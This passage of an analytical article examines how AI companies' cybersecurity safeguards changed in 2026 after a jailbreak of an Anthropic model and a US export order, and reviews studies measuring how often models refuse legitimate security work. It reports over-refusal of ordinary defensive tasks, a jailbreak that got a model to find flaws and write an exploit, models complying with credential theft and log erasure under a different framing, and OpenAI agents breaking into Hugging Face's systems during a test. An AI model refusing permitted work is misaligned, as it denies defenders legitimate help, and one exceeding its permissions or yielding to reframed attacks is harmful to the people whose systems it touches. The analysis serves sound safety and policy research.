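Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had dealt with the problem. According to the official who spoke to Axios, the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate, and the company then made more. Anthropic doesn't mention this rejection in its account. It says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. The two accounts may both be true, since safeguards can be strong in general and still miss a particular technique.

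Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give some information but not enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic promised to reduce these false positives but did not publish how many there were.

The classifier seems to offer little protection against the specific behaviour that alarmed the government. Requests it blocks still go to Opus 4.8, one of the models Anthropic found could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration. An attacker who wanted only what Amazon's researchers obtained could therefore get it from Opus, unless the safeguards on Opus also stopped the request. The classifier makes more sense as a precaution against someone extending the technique to tasks that only Fable can do.

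The fallback also limits the damage to defenders. A programmer whose harmless debugging request trips the classifier will usually still get an answer, though from a weaker model. The difference may not matter on an easy bug, but it matters more on a hard one, when a defender has the most reason to pay for Fable.

In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris says her prediction came true, because coding and debugging are the daily work of defence. She was right about the direction of the change, as Anthropic admits. But she had also said the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed, and a block rate above 99% is evidence against that if it holds outside Anthropic's tests. Nobody has published a measurement of how much time defenders lose because of the new classifier.

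Whether the classifier is a ratchet depends on its purpose. If it was meant to give the government a few weeks to protect its own systems, the reason for it should lapse once that work is done, but if it was meant to block a technique that still works without the classifier, the reason remains. The export controls were not a strong ratchet, since the government removed them within three weeks.

### Would a severity scale have helped?

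Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to rate jailbreaks by severity. When Fable returned, the company proposed a four-criterion scale it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The table applies this scale to the technique in Amazon's report, but neither Anthropic nor the government has published an official score.

| Criterion | What would earn a high score | Amazon's technique |
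|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It speeds up even experts well beyond what existing tools allow | Low, if Anthropic's tests are right |
| Breadth | It works for many different kinds of attack | Low on Anthropic's account, which says it unlocked one borderline behaviour |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker can use it on the first or second try | Hard to judge from outside |
| Discoverability | It is widely known and available online | Higher after June 12, once people began discussing it publicly |

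On this reading, the technique was a minor problem, and the response to it made it better known. A low score agreed in advance might have stopped the alarm early. Amazon's researchers could then have reported it to Anthropic as a minor jailbreak, and Jassy might have had no reason to mention it to the White House.

The proposed scale probably would not have changed the government's mind once officials were alarmed. Anthropic made much the same argument on June 12, when it told them that other models could do what Fable had done, and they were not persuaded. They disagreed with the company about how much the technique unlocked, and a scale could resolve that only if both sides accepted the same tests and the same judge. The proposal is also voluntary, so a low score would not prevent the Commerce Department from issuing another order.

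Another weakness is that all four criteria measure danger, and none measures how much a fix would hinder defenders. Blocking a low-scoring jailbreak might still be worthwhile if the fix disrupted no legitimate work, while blocking a moderate one might not be if the fix disrupted thousands of debugging sessions. The proposal includes a promise of immediate action against the most severe jailbreaks but no guidance on when a company should leave a minor one alone. Anthropic added the classifier even though it had already concluded that the Amazon technique was minor.

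Anthropic's other promises may affect future launches more. It offered government partners expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and said it would share new safeguards for independent testing. Earlier testing could catch a problem before anyone has to recall a model. The early access also gives officials regular chances to ask for stricter limits in private, where defenders can't object.

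### How much of the blocking did the order cause?

Most of the system that blocks defenders' requests was in place on June 9, including the fallback to Opus 4.8, the list of blocked uses and the unusually wide safety margin. The order led to one more classifier and an unknown number of extra false positives.

According to Anthropic's launch figure, the original safeguards interrupted at most 5% of sessions. If they interrupted that many and the new classifier interrupted another 2.5%, two-thirds of the interruptions would still come from the launch safeguards. The order would account for most interruptions only if the new classifier more than doubled the total. Anthropic's description of the change doesn't suggest an increase that large, but the 5% covers biology and other subjects as well as security, and the increase may have been much steeper for people who spend all day debugging.

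A before-and-after comparison could understate the order's effect. Anthropic had said at launch that it expected to block fewer benign requests over time, so without the order Fable might have been less strict by July than it was in June. The engineers who spent those weeks satisfying the government also had less time to reduce false positives. But the comparison could also overstate the effect, because Anthropic routinely updates its classifiers when it learns of new jailbreaks and might have blocked Amazon's technique on its own. The public had used Fable for less than four days before the shutdown, which is too short to show how the limits were changing. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic adjusted the limits again with Fable 5.1 in September.

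Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* holds the government far more responsible. It says the administration forced American AI companies to limit their models' security abilities as a condition of release, and that this is why the AI company Hugging Face had to turn to Chinese models during an attack in July. The column discloses that its author is engaged to an Anthropic employee.

The statement is largely right about Fable's return on July 1. The government had taken the model off the market, its testers reportedly rejected the first fixes, and it lifted the controls only after Anthropic had made further changes. Anthropic describes the work as cooperation, but it had little choice while its main product was unavailable.

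The statement is wrong about the launch, because Anthropic chose its wide margin before any export order existed and for its own reasons. Officials had been in close contact with the company for weeks and may have influenced that choice, but there is no sign that they dictated it. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the planned release several times and that the government had not objected.

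Platformer's claim about more than one company is harder to check. OpenAI was negotiating with the government over GPT-5.6 when Fable returned, and Moussouris believed every American developer was under pressure to adopt stricter safeguards to avoid the same treatment. Neither shows that officials required a particular limit on an OpenAI model.

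## Were the AI limits loosened, and did incidents or rising capability tighten them?

Anthropic has loosened Fable's cybersecurity limits at least twice since the June order, so limits don't only tighten, even on the model where an incident most clearly led to a restriction. The cause of the tightening is less clear. In 2026, limits usually tightened when a more capable model launched, and the classifier added in July is the only clear case of a new limit that followed an incident without such a launch.

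The table lists the main changes to cybersecurity safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic from February to November 2026.

| Date | Change | Direction | Stated reason | Users affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 5 | OpenAI adds automated monitoring to GPT-5.3-Codex | Tighter | Its most capable model yet for security work | Developers and security professionals |
| April | Anthropic blocks more security work in Claude Code and adds safeguards to Opus 4.7 | Tighter | A trial before a wider release of more capable models | Exploit developers, vulnerability researchers |
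| April 14 | OpenAI offers the more permissive GPT-5.4-Cyber | Looser | Partners had run into refusals | Vetted firms and researchers |
| June 9 | Anthropic launches Fable 5 with its widest safety margin | Tighter | Capability | All Fable users |
| June 22 | OpenAI lets security vendors build GPT-5.5 with trusted access into their products | Looser | Protecting the vendors' customers | Vendors and their customers |
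| July 1 | Anthropic adds a classifier to Fable 5 | Tighter | Amazon's jailbreak | Programmers, especially when debugging |
| August | Some researchers lose trusted access at OpenAI | Tighter for them | Technical error | At least five researchers |
| August 21 | Anthropic runs its code scanner on Mythos 5 | Looser | Giving defenders results without direct access to the model | Enterprise customers |
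| September 1 | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 | Looser | Customer feedback, fewer false positives | All Fable users |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | Tighter | Capability, and lessons from an incident | All users, flagged accounts most |
| November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 | Looser | Fewer blocks with equally robust safeguards | All Fable users |

### Launches and incidents

In February, OpenAI said that models could now work alone for hours or days, and it added classifiers to look for suspicious activity. No announced attack preceded the change. OpenAI warned that the classifiers might affect legitimate security work while it adjusted them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since then.

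Anthropic's April changes also came before any government order. According to PiunikaWeb, researchers found that Claude Code had begun refusing exploit work it had done days earlier. If anything earlier in the conversation had looked like a violation, even a simple follow-up could fail, and the researcher had to start again. Anthropic also reduced the security abilities of Opus 4.7, and ITPro reported that Anthropic's tests of new safeguards on that model could shape a public release of Claude Mythos. In the month before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards. These steps look like preparation for a more capable model.

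The July classifier is different because the model hadn't changed. Fable 5 was as capable on July 1 as on June 9, so rising capability can't explain why its safeguards became stricter in between. Officials' beliefs about its capability could have changed, however.

### When an incident reveals a capability

Incidents and rising capability are hard to separate as causes because an incident often shows people what a model can do. Over the summer, OpenAI agents running a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, writes that the agents combined previously unknown flaws with login details that had leaked online. The incident embarrassed OpenAI, and it was also evidence that its models could carry out a real break-in without help.

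A company that tightens its limits after an incident may fear blame, or it may have learned that the danger is greater than it thought. Its announcement could be the same in either case.

OpenAI cited both rising capability and an earlier incident as reasons for Astra's limits. It rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. The rating means that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also said it had applied lessons from the Hugging Face incident, although Astra was not involved in it.

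The effects of the incident and of rising capability can be separated a little. OpenAI later tested the safeguards its public products had at the time and believes they would have prevented the incident. If so, the incident exposed a weakness in how the company ran its own experiments and gave it little reason to refuse more of its customers' requests. The changes that follow most directly from the incident are tighter isolation during training and a monitor that stops a model from exceeding its permissions. The monitor does affect customers, because it can interrupt long-running tasks unrelated to security. When it interrupts a task run through OpenAI's API, the task simply stops.

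Astra's stricter refusals are easier to attribute to capability. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk (*Safety overview*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the version for ordinary customers refuses "advanced cybersecurity tasks". OpenAI said it expected these safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants.

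This division relies on OpenAI's own account, and the company has an interest in saying that its public safeguards were already good enough. But tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute show that the capability was real. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both models, with their safeguards off, broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer of the two, also has OpenAI's Critical rating, so the stated reason for the September limits still applies.

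Anthropic loosened Fable's limits on the same day that OpenAI announced Astra's, but the contrast between the two companies can't show what effect the Hugging Face incident had. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, in the lower of its own two risk tiers for cyberattacks, and it was loosening limits that had been unusually strict. It had also had trouble of its own, and in August it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

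Rising capability doesn't always lead to stricter limits either. In a test of exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit in 98.0% of attempts, up from 88.4% for Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Yet Fable 5.1 blocks fewer requests than Fable 5. Anthropic still cites capability as its reason for keeping a wide safety margin. The most likely explanation is that capability determines how cautiously a company launches a new class of model, and the company can then relax its limits as its classifiers improve.

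### Researchers who lost access in August

The August withdrawals may not have been a reaction to the Hugging Face incident, though they look like one. Five researchers told the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI had revoked their trusted access, according to SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*. OpenAI blamed a technical error and told one of them that "this was an issue on our end".

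There is some reason to doubt the explanation, because OpenAI was tightening its internal security that summer, but a company that had decided to remove risky users would have little reason to apologise to them. If the explanation is true, these were false positives that affected whole accounts, and they should not count as a change of policy. The researchers still lost the tool while the error lasted, and people who had already verified their identity could not have predicted it.

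### What fell by 60%?

Anthropic's launch announcement told Claude Code users to expect "around 60% fewer interventions per session" from Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards (quoted in Kelly, *Claude Fable 5.1*). An intervention is any time the safeguards interrupt the work. The figure is an average across Claude Code users, most of whom are presumably ordinary programmers, so a malware analyst may have noticed much less change.

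The fall came partly from a new permission and partly from fewer mistakes. Fable 5.1 lets anyone use it to search source code, the text that programmers write, for vulnerabilities. Opus 5, a less capable model, already allowed this. Fable 5.1 still blocks the same search in binaries, the compiled programs that computers run. The Rundown's *Fable 5.1 restarts frontier competition with fewer interruptions and new cost tradeoffs* notes that requests for penetration testing and exploit generation also still go to an Opus model.

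Anthropic reasons that people with the source code are more often defenders, while attackers tend to have only the binary. This distinction works well for a company checking its own product but poorly for open-source software, because attackers can read that code too. It also does little to help a hospital check a program it bought, since the hospital probably has only the binary. Anthropic accepted some extra risk when it allowed the search, in order to make the model more useful.

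In June, Amazon's researchers alarmed the government by getting Fable to identify software flaws. Fear of blame should then have especially discouraged Anthropic from loosening its limits, but less than three months later it allowed everyone to ask for much the same thing, provided they had the source code. In one case Fable also wrote an exploit for the researchers, and Anthropic still means to block that sort of output.

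The safeguards also began blocking less defensive work. Anthropic took a sample of security-related sessions with two older models and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones, which involved tasks such as writing secure code, fixing known flaws and responding to incidents. It then checked how many each set of safeguards would block. Fable 5.1's blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's, though more than Opus 5's. On a separate set of harmful requests, Fable 5.1's classifiers got the top score. That suggests Anthropic did not simply let through more harmful requests, although searching source code no longer counts as harmful, so allowing it can't lower the score.

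How much the classifier improved depends on how common source-code searches were. Suppose, for illustration, that they caused 30 of every 100 interventions on Fable 5. Allowing them would leave 70, and improvements to the classifier would have to remove another 30 to bring the total down to 40. If the searches had caused 60 of every 100, allowing them would explain the whole fall without any improvement in the classifier. Anthropic's test on defensive sessions makes the second case unlikely, but it doesn't give the real proportion.

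### Sixty percent fewer than when?

Fable 5 had two main sets of cyber safeguards, the launch version of June 9 and the stricter version of July 1. Only safeguards looser than the launch version would show that Anthropic had done more than reverse the tightening that followed the order. Kelly and The Rundown both use the "previous" Fable 5 safeguards as the baseline. That presumably refers to the version in use just before September, which was the July version with any later adjustments.

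Even so, Fable 5.1 probably interrupts people less than Fable 5 did before the order. If the July classifier doubled interventions from 100 to 200, for example, a 60% cut would leave 80. Fable 5.1 would interrupt people more than the launch version only if the July classifier had raised interventions to more than 2.5 times the launch level. Anthropic's description of more frequent flags during coding and debugging doesn't suggest an increase that large.

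Anthropic's system card supports this. It says Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did "at launch", by which the company normally means June. The card gives no percentage, and Anthropic defines false positives narrowly, but the direction of the change matches the arithmetic. Fable 5.2 then cut cyber blocks by about another 60%.

So for most programmers, the tightening after the order seems to have lasted about two months. Penetration testers without an exemption have gained little from the loosening, but the order isn't the reason. Anthropic blocked their work at launch, before the order, and Pogorelec reports that it still did in November.

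### Biology as a comparison

The order could still have had a weak ratchet effect if Anthropic would otherwise have loosened Fable's cyber limits sooner or further. The biology safeguards offer a rough comparison, because they were also very broad when Anthropic launched Fable 5, but the government's complaint was about hacking.

On August 7, Anthropic announced that an update had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests, compared with the classifier Fable had at launch. Staff had consulted experts inside and outside the company, rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, and retrained it. Users could now ask about symptoms, lab results and school biology with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model.

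The biology safeguards were therefore loosened more than three weeks before the cybersecurity ones, and by a larger percentage. We would expect this if the order had held back the cyber safeguards, but there are several other possible explanations.

- At launch Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries, including plainly harmless ones, so there was more to release at little risk.
- The 85% covers several products and compares with the launch, whereas the 60% covers Claude Code and probably compares with July.
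- Anthropic may think a mistake in one field would be worse than a mistake in the other.
- The order affected biology users as well. It took the whole model offline for almost three weeks, and staff who might have worked on biology may have been busy with the government.

The November figures weaken the case for a lasting effect. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests and about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1. If the successive cuts can be multiplied, biology blocks fell from a starting level of 100 to 15 in August and 9 in November. Cybersecurity blocks fell from 100 to 40 in September and 16 in November, about the level biology had reached in August.

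If the order did slow the loosening of the cyber safeguards, defenders may have waited roughly three months longer for it. That estimate is uncertain. If the July classifier had doubled interventions, the November cyber level would be 32% of the launch level instead of 16%. The percentages also come from different groups of users, and one company's record in two fields can't show what it would have done in a summer without the order.

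### Did complaints drive the loosening?

Customers clearly had some influence. Kelly notes that Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.1 opens by listing feedback on safeguards among three things the release addresses. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to AI models, told Axios that the company's users wanted to rely less on Claude, in part because of the interruptions. Perla is not neutral, since a routing company presumably benefits when customers use several models. It was also a bad time for Anthropic to lose customers. Axios reported that people widely expected it to file for a stock market listing that month.

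OpenAI also responded to complaints, designing GPT-5.4-Cyber to reduce "unnecessary friction" after some security partners said earlier models had refused dual-use questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In June it began letting approved vendors use GPT-5.5 with looser limits inside their own products, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

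Complaints probably affected how quickly Anthropic loosened the limits more than whether it loosened them. The company had already promised to reduce false positives on the day it launched Fable 5, before most users had tried it. Anthropic also says it uses reports of wrongly blocked requests to narrow its safeguards, so a complaint can help improve the classifier as well as put pressure on the company.

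Some people who complained got much more than others. Programmers whose ordinary work had set off the safeguards got fewer interruptions. Tim Becker, whose exploit-development sessions stopped working in April, had argued that serious attackers run their own models and that the blocks mostly affected defenders. Seven months later, Fable still blocked exploit generation for everyone. Anthropic offered specialists a separate route, through verification or through its code scanner, Claude Security. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the scanner returns findings and suggested fixes without letting customers instruct Mythos directly.

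This difference could mean that Anthropic listens to its largest group of customers, or equally that writing exploits is more dangerous than debugging. Both are probably true, and both lead to the same policy.

OpenAI's documented loosening applied to verified users and customers of approved vendors. The company says its cyber safeguards for everyone else grew stronger with every launch from February to September. Of the changes in the table, this tightening comes closest to a strong ratchet. But the launches mostly explain it, seven months is a short time, and the models were becoming more dangerous throughout.

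### A test that has just begun

On December 5, 2026, the two companies published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

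The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public, so this dangerous capability came to light without an attack. The publicity could still put as much pressure on the companies as an attack would. If the new safeguards are strict, the capability will be enough to explain that at first.

Later evidence will be more informative. The weaknesses don't affect the newer US encryption standards, and both companies plan to switch their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. As other organisations do the same, attacks on the old algorithms will become less useful, and part of the reason for the safeguards will disappear. If the models still refuse to help engineers test old cryptographic code long after that, or if the refusals have spread to cryptography that was never at risk, that would be evidence of a ratchet. Measuring this requires asking current models a fixed set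 of cryptography questions now, because the baseline can't be reconstructed once the safeguards have changed.

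## How often do models refuse legitimate security work?

No independent group appears to have tested a model on the same security tasks before and after a change in its safeguards. Published studies each cover a single point in time, and their results differ widely because researchers tested different models on different requests. In the most detailed study, Campbell and colleagues at the data company Scale AI examined 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers.

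### The competition study

Each prompt was a single request with no follow-up. The answers came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Software searched the answers for stock phrases such as "I'm unable to" and counted any match as a refusal.

| Prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| Answered by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| Answered by GPT-4o | 10.2% |
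| Answered by Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| Claiming authorisation | 21.8% |
| Not claiming authorisation | 11.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Attack vocabulary means any of 11 terms, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell". System hardening means changing a computer's settings to make it harder to break into, so it is surprising that it tops the list. Log analysis needs little language that an attacker would also use.

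Models refused prompts containing attack vocabulary nearly three times as often as other prompts. The overall refusal rate was 12.2%, close to the 11.2% for prompts without such vocabulary, so few prompts can have contained any. The published percentages are consistent with about 118 prompts with attack vocabulary, of which the models refused 36. The other 255 refusals, nearly nine in ten of the total, were for prompts that used none of the 11 attack terms.

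Models refused 50.0% of prompts that combined attack vocabulary with a claim of authorisation, the highest rate in the study. That works out to about five refusals in ten prompts, too small a sample to support a firm conclusion.

### Does claiming permission make things worse?

Students who say they are authorised may make riskier requests, which would raise their refusal rate even if the claim had no effect on the models. To test this, Campbell and colleagues had a language model rewrite refused prompts to remove the claim but keep the technical request. The group's refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the claim itself seems to have caused some of the refusals.

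This is better evidence than the simple comparison, but the researchers report no control in which they sent the same prompts again unchanged. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so if the researchers resubmitted only the prompts that had failed, the rate could fall but not rise, even with the same wording. The drop also amounts to only about ten responses.

In their published example, a student asked Llama for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train people for a competition. Llama refused the original request but helped with a rewrite that called the "competition try-out" a "challenge". The rewrite still mentioned cybersecurity practice, so it is hard to tell which change mattered. The student had a legitimate purpose, but many careful people would hesitate over that request from a stranger.

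### What the models react to

Campbell and colleagues also trained programs to predict which prompts the models would refuse. Each program's score is the chance that it rated a randomly chosen refused prompt as more likely to be refused than a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A program that used an embedding, a list of numbers representing the prompt's overall meaning, scored 0.827. One that used only whether the prompt contained attack vocabulary or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572.

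The researchers conclude that models refuse prompts that are close in meaning to something harmful, rather than simply matching keywords. On average, 32.7% of the ten prompts closest in meaning to a refused prompt were also refused, compared with 12.3% of the ten closest to an answered prompt.

The low keyword score is weaker evidence than it seems, because a word like "exploit" could greatly raise the risk of refusal and still predict refusals poorly overall. A word that appears in 5% of prompts, for example, can't help predict which of the other 95% will be refused.

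The 0.827 result could mean that models react crudely to anything that resembles an attack, or that they draw a sensible line a little too strictly, so it doesn't show that they fail to reason about requests. Embeddings capture what a prompt asks for, and some of these prompts asked for riskier things than others. An expert who refused only the riskiest would also produce clusters. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need experts to rate how dangerous each prompt was, then check whether models still refused the ones rated harmless.

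### How far to trust the 12.2%

To check the software, three of the researchers labelled 200 responses by hand. The software had flagged half of them as refusals, while the researchers counted only 35%, and the two agreed on 80% of the responses. Those figures imply that the software wrongly flagged 35 responses and missed 5 refusals.

Campbell and colleagues take this to mean that their refusal rates are upper bounds. But the sample can't be typical, because the software flagged only 12.2% of the full set. They probably chose 100 flagged responses and 100 others. If so, about 65% of the 291 flagged responses were real refusals, or 189, and about 5% of the other 2,099 were refusals the software missed, or 105. The sum is 294, almost exactly the published total. The overall rate may therefore be about right, though the 5% rests on only five responses and the true overall rate could plausibly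 be from 10% to 18%.

The comparisons are less reliable than the total. The phrases that the software counted as refusals included "could be used for", but a model that fully answers a question about an exploit may well add that the exploit could be used for harm. The software therefore probably mislabeled answers as refusals more often when the prompt contained attack vocabulary, which would exaggerate the refusal rate for those prompts.

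The scope of the 12.2% figure is also unclear. Campbell and colleagues say it combines flat refusals, polite deflections and answers too vague to act on. But Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, calls the same figure "outright refusal" and says vague answers would push it higher. Campbell's later description is probably closer to what the software measured, because the phrases it searched for would catch a vague answer only if the answer also contained a warning or an apology.

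Campbell and colleagues say they compared each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they report no result, so we don't know whether teams that met more refusals scored lower.

The largest problem for the ratchet claim is that all three models date from 2024, and one date can't show a trend. Nobody appears to have repeated the study on 2026 models, and there is reason to expect different results. In 2024 the refusals came mostly from the models' own training. On Fable 5.1, Anthropic uses a probe that monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. A claim of authorisation could affect that system quite differently from the 2024 models.

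The models may have changed too. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it can't verify, and counts this as a fault. This doesn't show that defenders get fewer refusals, but it is a reason not to assume that the 2024 pattern still holds.

### Other tests, before and since

Meta had already measured over-refusal in security with CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests released in 2024. Its false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model turns down because they look harmful. Campbell and colleagues point out that the CyberSecEval 2 prompts were synthetic, and they present their own set as the first from a real event. Synthetic prompts are easier to share and repeat, while the competition prompts show what people type when they are under attack. More general tests of over-refusal, such as XSTest and OR-Bench, cover many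 sensitive subjects and reveal little about security work.

The most relevant 2026 test produced far higher refusal rates. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) built simple practice servers with deliberate flaws and asked eight models, working as agents, to attack them. The servers were harmless, but the researchers made them appear at the web addresses of real government, health care, power or transport sites. A tester can do this by editing one file on a computer.

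| Model | Harmless challenges refused |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 100% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% |

These count as false refusals because no real site was at risk. But a model that refuses to attack what looks like a hospital is behaving well unless it can find out that the hospital isn't there. Jones and colleagues argue that agents can often find this out by checking where the address leads, but most of the models relied on the address itself. The low rates at the bottom of the table don't show better judgement either. Jones and colleagues attribute Gemini 3.1 Pro's low rate to a general unwillingness to refuse security tasks.

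The test shows how much one detail of a task can matter. It doesn't measure how often models refuse ordinary defenders, because few of them test practice servers made to look like they belong to power companies.

Differences between models are just as wide in biology. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave many models the same research prompts and found refusal rates from under 1% to about 95%. The rate also depended on what counted as a refusal. Across all models, it was 30.2% counting only clear refusals and 47.3% including partial answers and failures to respond. A security study could accurately report either kind of figure.

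### Why a 5% average says little about defenders

Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5, fallback in under 5% of sessions, seems low by comparison. The Hacker News points out that the figure counts every fallback, including correct ones, so it is an upper bound on total disruption and not a false-positive rate. A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief treated it as a false-positive rate and reported seeing many more blocks than that in testing. Routine terms such as CVEs (catalogue numbers for publicly known flaws) frequently triggered the fallback. Both accounts could be correct, because Anthropic averaged over all users and the practitioner was testing security prompts.

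An invented mix of users shows how this works.

| Users | Sessions | Share interrupted | Sessions interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security workers | 20,000 | 60% | 12,000 |
| Everyone else | 980,000 | 2% | 19,600 |
| All users | 1,000,000 | 3.2% | 31,600 |

Anthropic could truthfully describe this as fallback in under 5% of sessions, although most security workers' sessions would trigger a fallback. A group's fallback rate can't exceed the overall rate divided by the group's share of sessions. If security work made up 20% of sessions, an overall rate of 5% would mean a rate of at most 25% for security work. If it made up 5% of sessions or less, the overall rate would set no limit. A fall in the overall rate, such as the 60% cut that came with Fable 5.1, is no more informative about security work.

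The share of sessions with at least one block also depends on session length. If a classifier blocks one request in 100 at random, a session of five requests has about a 5% chance of at least one block, and a session of 100 has about a 63% chance. An agent working through a long task will therefore meet more interruptions than someone who asks a few questions, even if both do the same kind of work.

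Independent testers also found that fallbacks and refusals were more common on specialist work than on average. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* collects their results from around the June launch. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, saw fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the rate was about 35%. Vals AI, another testing firm, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

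Vals AI also calculated scores that counted each refusal as a failure. This lowered Fable's overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the model's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%.

Refusal rates can differ widely even among cybersecurity questions. An unsigned test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 multiple-choice questions to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Fable blocked all 15 on high-school biology and none of the 15 on computer security, while Opus answered everything. Fifteen security questions are too few to rule out a true block rate of up to about 18%, but the contrast with Vals AI's result is large. The most likely explanation is that the security classifier is triggered by practical work rather than textbook knowledge. If so, a test built from exam questions would miss most of the refusals defenders complain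 about.

*Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, describes a practical security task that two models did not complete. Ng's team asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each in its maker's own coding tool, to review the security of OpenWorker, an open-source program the team had written. One stopped partway through, and the other tried to hand over to a weaker model. The team finished the review with open-weight models. Ng had an interest in promoting open tools, including OpenWorker, but the task itself is hard to object to. Weeks later, Anthropic opened this kind of work to everyone by allowing Fable 5.1 to search source code for flaws, so a refusal rate measured on that task in August would have been out of date by September.

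### Judging a request by its content

Identifying mistaken refusals in these tests requires a standard for what a model should refuse. Banning whole topics blocks too many defenders, and relying on the user's stated purpose rewards people who lie about it. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose judging a request by what it would accomplish. Most of them work at Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models. They rate each request on five scales.

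- **Offensive action contribution:** how much of an attack the model would carry out if it complied.
- **Offensive risk:** how much harm the attack could do, assuming the user means harm.
- **Technical complexity:** how much expertise the answer would supply.
- **Defensive benefit:** how much the answer could improve someone's security.
- **Expected frequency for legitimate users:** how often honest users ask for such a thing.

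Their main example is a request to search a company's cloud storage for files that seem to contain passwords, download them and erase the logs. Three leading models refused it after an openly malicious introduction but carried out the same actions after a different one. Experts rated the request as a meaningful part of an attack, with medium risk, little defensive benefit and few honest uses, so a policy based on content would probably refuse it with either introduction.

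Ignoring a user's stated purpose completely seems too strict, though. A claim of authorisation proves little, but a model can reasonably give more weight to an admission of criminal intent, because people rarely make one falsely.

The scales do separate requests that cruder systems treat alike. Common lists of attack techniques group making a script run whenever someone logs in to Windows with making software load whenever a Cisco network device starts. The experts rated the Windows task, which administrators do all the time, as less risky, simpler and much more common among honest users.

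A provider still has to turn the ratings into a rule. One strict rule in the paper allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. It would refuse the routine Windows request, because the experts rated its defensive benefit as negligible. The administrator's test of a web server for one known flaw, from the first section, probably has moderate defensive benefit, so the model would help if the experts rated the risk low and refuse if they rated it medium.

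Experts sometimes disagree on such ratings. Linder and colleagues report a dispute over how much skill it takes to extract data from the file where Windows networks store users' password records. They consider the frequency scale highly subjective and recommend basing it on data from real requests. People did all the labelling, but a provider would need to automate it to handle millions of requests.

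The framework also judges each prompt separately. An attacker can split a job into steps that each look harmless, as happened in an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* acknowledges that providers need other controls to catch this. The framework also can't distinguish defenders from attackers who send the same request.

### A test that could settle the ratchet claim

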